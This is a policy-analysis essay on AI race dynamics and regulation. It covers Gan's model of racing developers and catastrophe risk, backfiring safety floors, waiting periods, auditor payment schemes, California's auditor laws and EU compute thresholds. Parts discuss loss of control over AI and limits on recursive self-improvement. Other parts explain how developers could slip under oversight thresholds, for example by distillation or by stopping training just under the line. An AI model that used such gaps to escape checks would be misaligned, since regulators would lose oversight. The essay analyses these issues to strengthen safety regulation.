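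Adding or removing one developer changes the research share greatly because the value of a month rises only slowly when that share is high. The hurdle rises from 5.0% a month for two developers to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, which is enough to raise the research share from 11% to 50% and then to the maximum. Gan holds total danger constant at any given speed as he adds developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall, but total risk still rises with every addition from one developer to five. This result agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and contradicts Polborn's earlier one. It doesn't settle the case for mergers, because every developer in Gan's model has the same computing power, while a merged company would have twice as much.

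Restraint by one developer lowers the risk of catastrophe far less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule achieves. Most of the improvement comes from the restrained developer's own models, since the chance would be about 61% even if its rivals didn't respond. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a slight cut by speeding up.

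In the model, publishing all capability findings immediately would slow developers as much as the common rule does, because nobody could get a head start and the contest would disappear. If one of the three developers did extra research, it would bring forward their shared arrival date and raise their shared hazard, each by a third as much as if all three did the same. Each developer would therefore weigh earlier arrival against the hazard just as the industry would. Gan warns that real publication comes with delays, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model also leaves out people who might use published findings to do harm, because the catastrophe it covers is a loss of control over AI.

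### Why audits don't remove the incentive to hurry

The accord's four layers don't change any term in the hurdle formula. The prize and the value of a head start stay the same, and each developer still ignores most of the danger it creates. Audits can make development safer, but they don't change how much a developer gains by speeding up.

Gan estimates how much the audits might achieve by getting developers to do more safety work. If every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The takeoff shortens to about 16 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

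Developers speed up because safety work makes speed less dangerous. Suppose audits made safety research 25% more productive. If developers kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by putting 61% of their computing power into research, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

Even so, a fall from 75% to 53.6% is larger than a single developer achieves by almost stopping its research. The model probably also exaggerates how much of the benefit developers would give back. A developer that spends 75% on research and 25% on safety has nothing left for customers. This doesn't matter in the model, which ignores revenue during the takeoff, but a real company would need the money. The greater weakness is that the accord doesn't require anyone to spend anything on safety.

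Audits could also slow development directly by holding up a training run until the company fixes a faulty control, an effect Gan's model does not cover. The accord requires companies to fix the problems they find, but not to stop work in the meantime. Each company also hires its own auditor, and a company in a race has a reason to choose one that rarely causes delays.

The accord's auditors might be more useful for enforcing a later rule. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside auditors with extensive access check how each company divides its computing power. The accord's auditors could do this if Congress or the companies set a limit for them to check. Gan points out that turning the existing four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

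### How much depends on the fit

Gan is the sole author of the working paper. He discloses that he used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of its output. A reader can verify the hurdles and arrival dates with a calculator because they come from short formulas, but the probabilities of catastrophe depend on his code.

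A more serious problem is that the racing speed is an input, since Gan set κ to make racing developers choose a research share of 50%. At that share the value of a month is 8.3%, and discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of it. The model attributes the remaining 7.5 points to competition for the prize, even if developers actually hurry because they think the danger is small or because they fear China.

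The fitted κ implies that a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. That figure is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the results are sensitive to κ. If κ were half as large, racing developers would spend 8% on research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If κ were twice as large, they would spend 95% and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%.

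The share of the danger attributed to the contest also depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. The table gives the hurdle and the chance of catastrophe with and without each force.

| | Developer counts a third of the hazard it adds | Developer counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Contest** | 8.25% a month, 75% | 2.75% a month, 33% |
| **No contest** | 0.75% a month, 12% | 0.25% a month, 6% |

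Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest lowers the chance only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, were three times as large. The percentages in the table are more useful to a regulator than the contest's share, since they show that removing either force alone would more than halve the risk.

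If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, the fit fails because no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium. In an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay at the racing speed lowers hazard by 10.8% through extra safety knowledge and raises it by 2.6% through longer exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, the same total danger falls in half the time, so longer exposure raises hazard by 6.4% and delay helps much less. A developer whose rivals chose 50% would then do better either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible. If Gan instead keeps κ at 0.075, developers race at the maximum speed, with a 77% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 10% under a common rule. Racing is therefore still more dangerous than a common rule, but developers no longer race at the assumed speed of 50%. Takeoffs this short are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this period, as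 Gan reports them, run from 9 to 18 months.

The contest's average share of the difference also depends on the assumed danger. It drops from 65% to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule lowers to about 4%. If the full-speed chance is below about 12%, the fit fails again, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the assumed speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the chance of catastrophe given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an overall estimate, but a regulator who put that chance at 10% could not use his fitted contest.

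Finally, each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't slow down on condition that its rivals do, or speed up when one of them breaks a promise. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold depends partly on this restriction. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which can watch and respond to each other, do slow down together when the hazard is high enough. Gan's baseline hazard averages about 0.92 a year, several times the level at which pacing became the only equilibrium in the earlier example. But profits might grow much faster during a takeoff than in that example, which would raise the hazard needed for firms to slow down. It's therefore unclear whether the two models imply different answers about whether these companies could slow down by themselves.

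## Safety rules that can backfire

In Gan's model, developers respond to better audits by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit. Other economists and computer scientists have described rules that could leave AI products less safe than having no rule. Three of these rules resemble ones that governments have passed or are considering: a minimum safety standard for companies that adapt AI models, a compulsory waiting period, and audits by private firms. Each result depends on an assumption about how companies deal with one another or with the regulator, most of which a regulator could check before writing the rule.

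### A minimum standard for the wrong company

Many AI products pass through two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, call them the generalist and the specialist. Their game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the generalist, the specialist or both.
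2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer still. The product then goes on sale.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety. Suppose revenue equals the product's final safety level, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the two split the revenue evenly. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level the generalist provides, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The generalist stops at 0.25 for the same reason, so the final level is 0.5.

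Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the specialist only. Products are already above that level, but the floor lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4. If the generalist does no safety work, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4 itself. This costs the specialist 0.16 and its half of the revenue is 0.20, so it still makes a small profit and complies. The generalist saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue, so it is better off doing nothing. Without the floor, doing nothing would have cut the final level to 0.25 and the generalist's revenue by 0.125, which is more than it would have saved.

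| Rule | Safety of the generalist's model | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.4, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 0.6, specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5, generalist only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

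With an even split, every floor for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Lower floors change nothing, and higher ones raise safety. In the third row, however, the generalist does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. (In the full game, the specialist knows the rule when it negotiates and could demand a larger share.) The harmful range widens as the generalist's share of the revenue grows, starting at 0.45 if the generalist gets 20% and at about 0.30 if it gets 80%.

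Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor backfires. This can happen even if the specialist's safety work costs ten times as much as in the example. Products then reach a safety level of only 0.275 without a rule, and floors between 0.16 and 0.275 make them less safe.

The last row of the table is better for everyone than having no rule. Without a rule, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it. Floors commit both companies to doing more, which gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation. But floors can also be too strict. At 1 and 2, neither company makes a profit, and above that there is no product.

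Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Both effects appeared in all three of their models of the bargain over revenue. In another example, one generalist supplies three specialists in different fields. A floor of 1.2 for all the specialists made the products less safe in two of the three fields, and adding a floor of 0.8 for the generalist prevented this. A regulator that sets one standard for many uses of AI faces the same difficulty, because a floor that is strict for one use may be weak for another.

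### Whether the generalist gets paid for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the supply chain differently and finds no such backfiring. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost and the provider does not. Both the provider and the agency can reduce such accidents by collecting more safety training data. The agency's own data fit its needs better, so 100 of its own examples might help it as much as 10,000 of the provider's, but the provider's examples help every agency.

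Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because each agency that cuts its accident costs gains partly at its rivals' expense. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it can negotiate cover only part of the benefit to its customers. A minimum standard for either the provider or the agencies raises safety investment, but a very strict one lowers profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

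Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and to the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the deal probably matters a lot too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix the split before the generalist does any safety work, so a generalist that neglects safety keeps its percentage. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before negotiating, so neglecting safety lowers its fee.

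In the example above, changing the timing alone stops the rule from backfiring. Suppose the specialist sees the generalist's model first, and the two then evenly split what the specialist can earn from it after paying for its own safety work. Without a rule, the final safety level is now 0.75. A floor of 0.7 for the specialist changes nothing. A floor of 0.9 leads the generalist to raise its contribution from 0.25 to 0.30, because a safer model saves the specialist more work and so sells for more.

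A regulator could read the contracts to find out which case applies. The danger is greatest if fees don't depend on how the model performs in safety tests and the specialist can't easily switch to another provider. The regulator should also test general-purpose models and finished products separately before it sets a floor. A floor for specialists may do harm if it is below what their products already achieve. A drop in the safety of the underlying models after the rule starts would be an early sign of that harm.

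Both game-theory models concern safety that customers pay for. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and a specialist that rents an AI model over the internet can do little to stop that model from helping someone else build a weapon. For such dangers, the standard has to apply to the generalist in any case.

### Waiting periods and the race to announce

A minimum standard sets how safe a model must be, while a compulsory delay sets only how long a developer must wait. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", argues that standards can produce the best possible outcome and that delays always make matters worse. The argument for standards is sound within Qi's model, but the argument about delays contains a mistake.

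Qi treats the release of AI models as a pre-emption game, in which each firm tries to act just before its rival. Two firms improve their models over time, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market. In Qi's main example, a model's quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), profits lose 10% of their value per unit of time, and the first firm gets 70% of the market. A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, when quality reaches 0.91. A firm that lets its rival go first also does best by releasing at that time, which gives it a payoff of 0.21.

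Releasing first becomes worth that much at 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. If a firm planned to release first any later, its rival would release just before it, so the first release comes at 0.38. Qi concludes that both firms release then, but Qi's own formulas give each firm only 0.15 if they do, and one of them would do better to wait until 2.40. Qi calculates that the best release date is 2.64, at a quality of 0.93, when the harm that poor models do to society is counted.

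If the regulator bans models with a quality below 0.93, neither firm can gain by releasing early. By the time a model passes, further waiting would only reduce profits, so both firms release as soon as the rule allows. This works only if the regulator can measure quality. Qi points out that European standards bodies have repeatedly fallen behind on technical standards for the AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay.

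The model also assumes that harm always falls as quality rises. That may be true of a chatbot's mistakes, but in most models of an AI race, danger grows with capability. A standard for frontier AI systems would have to measure safety directly, because the capabilities that help a system pass a test of general quality could also make it more dangerous.

Qi then replaces the standard with a compulsory wait between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it. Reviewers need a fixed version to examine, so the firm can't improve the model during the wait. Qi claims that firms would bring their announcements forward by exactly the length of the wait, so the release date would stay the same and the model would be worse. With a wait of 0.19, half the original development time, quality would drop from 0.32 to 0.17.

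This does not follow from the preprint's own payoff formula. If the model stays frozen after the announcement, the wait reduces the profit from every announcement date by the same percentage for both the first firm and the second, so it doesn't change the date at which going first becomes as good as going second. Firms still announce at 0.38 and release the same model 0.19 later. They would announce earlier only if they could keep improving the model during the wait, and then it would be as good at release as it would have been without the rule.

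A delay could lower quality if something else fixed the release date. If a large customer will choose a supplier on 1 June, for example, a 60-day review forces every bidder to stop work by early April. Qi also limits the claim to markets where competition is strong, the model is frozen, and the advantage comes from announcing rather than releasing. A regulator could check firms' sales contracts and product plans for fixed dates, and it could let firms correct faults during the review.

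### A wait before a model helps build the next one

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that Anthropic's version exempts safety work.

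Even if Qi's result about delays were correct, it would not apply directly to Amodei's delay. Qi's delay applies to sales, whereas Amodei's applies to a developer's own research, so under Amodei's a developer doesn't have to keep customers waiting or announce anything. The closest equivalent to an early announcement would be to end training early so that the wait starts sooner. If more training restarts the wait, a developer that stops early is left with a weaker research tool. If it doesn't, the developer could start the wait with a half-trained model and finish training it in the meantime. A law would therefore have to define when a model counts as new, and inspectors would need training records to enforce the definition.

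The rule is more likely to backfire by encouraging developers to take fewer, larger steps, because the wait applies once per model. At 60 days per model, three modest improvements in a year would require 180 days of waiting, while one large improvement would require only 60. People would then have fewer intermediate models to study, and each new model would differ more from those already tested. No one has yet modelled this effect, but a regulator could watch for it by tracking how much capability rises from one model to the next.

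Developers may have little incentive to avoid the rule, because the wait slows them less than it seems to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research could speed up. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because developers continue their research with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the reasoning suggests that the rule would have a modest effect and do little harm.

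The safety exemption and the agency's power to extend the wait could matter more than the wait's exact length. Safety and capability research often overlap, so a developer could label capability research as safety work, and inspectors would need to see what the new model was used for. If the agency extended the wait until the developer had shown that the model was safe, the rule would become a minimum standard. Amodei seems open to this. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he favours checkpoints at which a model that reaches a set capability can advance only with evidence of specific safety properties.

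### Paying auditors to find faults

Both kinds of rule need someone to judge whether a model is safe. Under one proposal, called a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies have to hire one of these regulators to check that they meet the targets. Competition among the regulators is supposed to encourage them to develop better tests.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, conclude that paying regulators a "bounty" for each fault they find would undermine the regulatory market, though it might seem an obvious way to make regulators thorough. They recommend "vigilant" payments instead, which a regulator receives unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

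Their model adds private regulators to the evolutionary race model of Han and colleagues. A regulator decides whether to pay for good tests and skilled staff. The companies see how thorough it is and decide how safe to be. Some are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only if the regulator is thorough. Suppose the government pays 2 per company, being thorough costs 1, a thorough regulator catches 80% of unsafe companies, and a careless one catches none. If the government discovers every fault that a regulator misses, the regulator's average profits per company are as follows.

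| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Inspection does the most good in the middle row, because a thorough regulator makes the companies safe. But the regulator then finds no faults, so it earns no bounty and loses money. Regulators become careless, and the companies stop being safe. A bounty makes thoroughness profitable only when at least 62.5% of the companies inspected are unsafe, and by then inspection has largely failed as a deterrent. Under vigilant payments, a thorough regulator earns 1 for keeping companies safe, while a careless one earns nothing.

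A regulator can deter unsafe companies without catching most of them, provided it completely stops the ones it catches. In the earlier dilemma-zone example, with a 60% risk of disaster, Bova and colleagues' payoff formulas show that safe companies take over if such a regulator catches more than about 24% of unsafe ones. At a 35% risk, it has to catch about 44%. Detection is more effective here than in the original model because a company that is caught loses its speed, and with it the prize.

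The perverse effect of bounties depends on companies knowing how thorough their regulator is and adjusting to it. A government could test this by checking whether companies change their safety work when they switch regulators.

The vigilant remedy makes its own demanding assumption, that the government learns about missed faults. If the government discovers only some of them, a careless regulator in the middle row keeps part of its payment. With a payment of 2, thoroughness is then profitable only if the government discovers more than half of the misses. If it discovers 10%, the payment has to exceed 10. The government could measure its discovery rate by having its own experts repeat a random sample of inspections. It could also give private regulators test models with planted faults.

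Generous payments have a disadvantage too, because they bring in thorough regulators even where the risk is low, and these regulators slow companies down for little benefit. Bova and colleagues advise against high payments unless AI could do great harm to outsiders. They also find that, under uncertainty, regulatory markets balance risk against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does. However, their model matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out the obvious danger that companies will pick the most lenient regulator when regulators compete for clients.

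### California's auditor laws

California took a step towards such a market on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state designate expert AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating auditors and write procedures for withdrawing a designation. A designated auditor may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the results. The company therefore can't pay extra for a favourable report or offer the auditor a bounty.

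That leaves a flat fee, which in Bova and colleagues' model gives auditors no reason to be thorough, because careless work earns the same fee and costs less. The threat of losing their designation could give them one. When deciding whether to revoke a designation, the agency must consider, among other things, whether the auditor failed to follow appropriate standards or acted in a way that casts doubt on its competence. If a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a careless one and the agency has a 10% chance of discovering a missed fault, the designation must be worth at least $10 million in future profits for the thorough audit to be more profitable. The chance of discovery could be low, because the law does not require the agency to repeat audits or look for missed faults.

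SB 813 also doesn't require companies to hire an auditor, unlike a regulatory market. The main legal incentive to hire one is that a court may consider the audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI model, although the audit doesn't settle the case. This rewards careful auditors only if courts, insurers and customers can tell a careful audit from a careless one. The agency could help them by publishing how often each auditor catches planted faults.

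## How many models a compute threshold will cover

Standards, waiting periods and audit rules all have to specify which AI models they apply to. Several rules use a compute threshold, which means they apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. That amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A lawmaker who picks a threshold is also implicitly forecasting how many models will exceed it, because that depends on how much computing power developers buy in later years.

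### Why rules count computation

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the main arguments for compute thresholds. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Because computation costs money, a threshold also spares most small firms. But Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk. They recommend that regulators use the threshold only as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and that tests of those models then determine what precautions they need.

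The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

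The threshold is low by current standards. About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would reach it in 100 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. In theory, all of them together could reach the threshold in four hours.

### From computing power to a number of models

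In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. They start from the total supply of computing power and work out how many models of each size it could train.

Kumar and Manning first project the computation used for all AI work. Training computation in a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast is for 3.4-fold annual growth in computation for AI work as a whole. They give the second figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective. The result is 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3, or about 4.1-fold growth a year.

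Next, they assume that 40% of this computation goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest is used to serve customers, run experiments and for other purposes.

Kumar and Manning then set the size of the largest model. In most past years, the largest model used between 10% and 50% of all training computation. They let this share vary from 5% to 50%, and they make low values more likely because they expect more developers to train very large models.

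The last step divides the training computation among models of different sizes. If m is a model's size as a fraction of the largest, the share of computation that goes to models of size m or smaller has been close to m^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models at least a tenth the size of the largest get 90% of the computation, and models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size get 9%. The program draws models at random in each size class until they use up that class's computation. Kumar and Manning ran the program 1,000 times with different inputs.

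The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns of results are running totals, and the last is the number of new models each year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
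| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The totals accelerate while the last column stays flat because, when k is 1, every tenfold size class contains about the same number of models, roughly 15 a year. Each class gets ten times as much computation as the class below it, but its models are also ten times as large. If computation grows 4.1-fold a year, the largest model becomes ten times larger in about 20 months, so the range of sizes above a fixed threshold widens by about 0.6 of a class each year. Each year should therefore bring about nine more new models above the threshold than the year before. The median for 10^25 FLOP is close to this pattern, rising by 22 models in 2025, then by 32, 40 and 48.

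The number of models in a class depends heavily on the largest model's share of the year's training computation. If that share is 5%, each class has room for about 56 models; if it is half, about five. The forecast therefore depends partly on a guess about how concentrated the industry will be.

### Why the medians are probably too low

Kumar and Manning treat their medians as a lower bound because Epoch AI's database includes only notable models. A model qualifies if it is highly cited, cost more than $1 million to train, has more than a million monthly users, achieved a record result or has clear historical importance. Nearly all models close to the largest size qualify, but many smaller ones do not, and by 2028 a model of 10^25 FLOP will be small by comparison. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were probably above 10^23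 FLOP at the time, but only 156 of them counted as notable.

The 90% intervals do not account for this problem. When Kumar and Manning allowed for it by shifting more computation towards smaller models, with k between 0.5 and 0.7, the median number of models covered by a 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2028 rose from 165 to 359, with an interval of 205 to 637.

The number of models subject to the AI Act could still be lower. The Act does not apply to models available only in China, for example, and it may not cover video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model might also have duties under the Act.

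Kumar and Manning tested their method by applying it to 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose the ranges for their inputs using data from the same years.

Epoch AI made its own forecast by projecting spending on the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 80 a year later, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24 and 47. The forecasts are similar for the earlier date, but they use the same database, so neither independently confirms the other. Epoch AI's low and high scenarios for the start of 2027 are 10 and 80 models, and a regulator would be wise to plan its staffing for this wider range.

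### What the newest counts show

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were also above that threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, which implies about 34 by the middle of the year, close to the 33 on Epoch AI's list. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

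No comparable public count seems to exist for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. That fits the forecast, but it is not a count. In late August, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It did not name them, and the companies asked do not necessarily have models above the threshold.

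Outsiders cannot do much better, because developers publish little about how much computation they use. Epoch AI rates its estimates as precise for only nine of the 33 models and gives no figure for eight. For several others it estimated computation from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known figures. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the model over the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

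Disclosure is incomplete even where the law requires it. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counts 39 of the training data summaries that the AI Act requires providers to publish, and about 20 models without a required summary. The Commission should know more than the public because providers have to notify it, but an official at its AI Office complained in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026).

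The forecast's inputs are easier to check. The 3.4-fold growth figure is based on the assumptions that the total computing power of AI chips grows 2.25-fold a year and that the share in use for AI work grows 1.5-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Replacing 2.25 with 2.5 would raise the 3.4 to about 3.8, so the combined figure of 4.1 looks reasonable.

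The 40% share for training looks too high, at least for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for research and half to serve customers, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than 25% of the total. Halving the training share would halve the compute used to train each model, but delay the forecast by only about six months.

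### When capability and computation come apart

Counting the models above a compute threshold is useful only if the threshold separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, but developers are finding more ways to make models more capable without a larger training run.

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year, which compounds to a factor of between 6 and 150 over three years. A model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 might therefore have needed less than 2 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the EU's threshold.

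A newer and better model can use less computation than its predecessor. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the computation of GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 10^25 reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI still counted the newer model as above the threshold, assuming that a better model must have used at least as much computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the reverse case of Grok 4, which used more training data than any earlier model but which evaluators did not find markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

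Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their ability comes from computation at run time, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the successful ones. Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the initial large training run, because later training usually added only about 1% to the computation. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts later training too. The difference hardly mattered in 2024, but developers have since used more computation for reinforcement learning. A model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of initial training and the same amount of reinforcement learning would be above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the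 recital's method and below it by Heim and Koessler's.

Distillation, training a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to deal with. The recital also counts the computation used to generate training data, but does not mention the much larger amount used to train the large model. A distilled model can therefore gain much of the large model's ability and still be far below the threshold.

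### Staying just under the line

A developer can avoid the presumption of systemic risk by stopping a training run just under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler think that this matters little, because a model trained with less computation will usually be less capable and so less risky. Developers far behind the leaders are the most likely to limit their training in this way, because they would give up the smallest share of their computation. One that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would give up about 17%, while one that planned 10^27 would give up 99%. However, distillation and better training methods weaken Heim and Koessler's argument, because they let a developer stay under the threshold while giving up less capability.

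Some known models were trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, including Meta's video generator Movie Gen and its Llama-3 70B. Nothing suggests that Meta was avoiding the rule, and it also trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

If many developers were avoiding the threshold, models should cluster just below it and leave a gap just above. Epoch AI's list shows no such gap: of the 25 models with a compute figure, six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But this is weak evidence of how developers behave now, because the list ends at about the time the duties began, in August 2025, and errors of a factor of two in the figures would blur any cluster. The Commission could test for avoidance properly if it required providers to report every run above, for example, 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

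### Moving the line or replacing it

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July postponed duties for "high-risk" systems, which are a separate category.

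Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would keep the number of covered models down for only about two years. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 77 models are above 10^25 at the end of 2026, and 81 are above 10^26 at the end of 2028. It is also unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower it, while the growing number of small developers above it, and any evidence that models above it are fairly harmless, are reasons to raise it.

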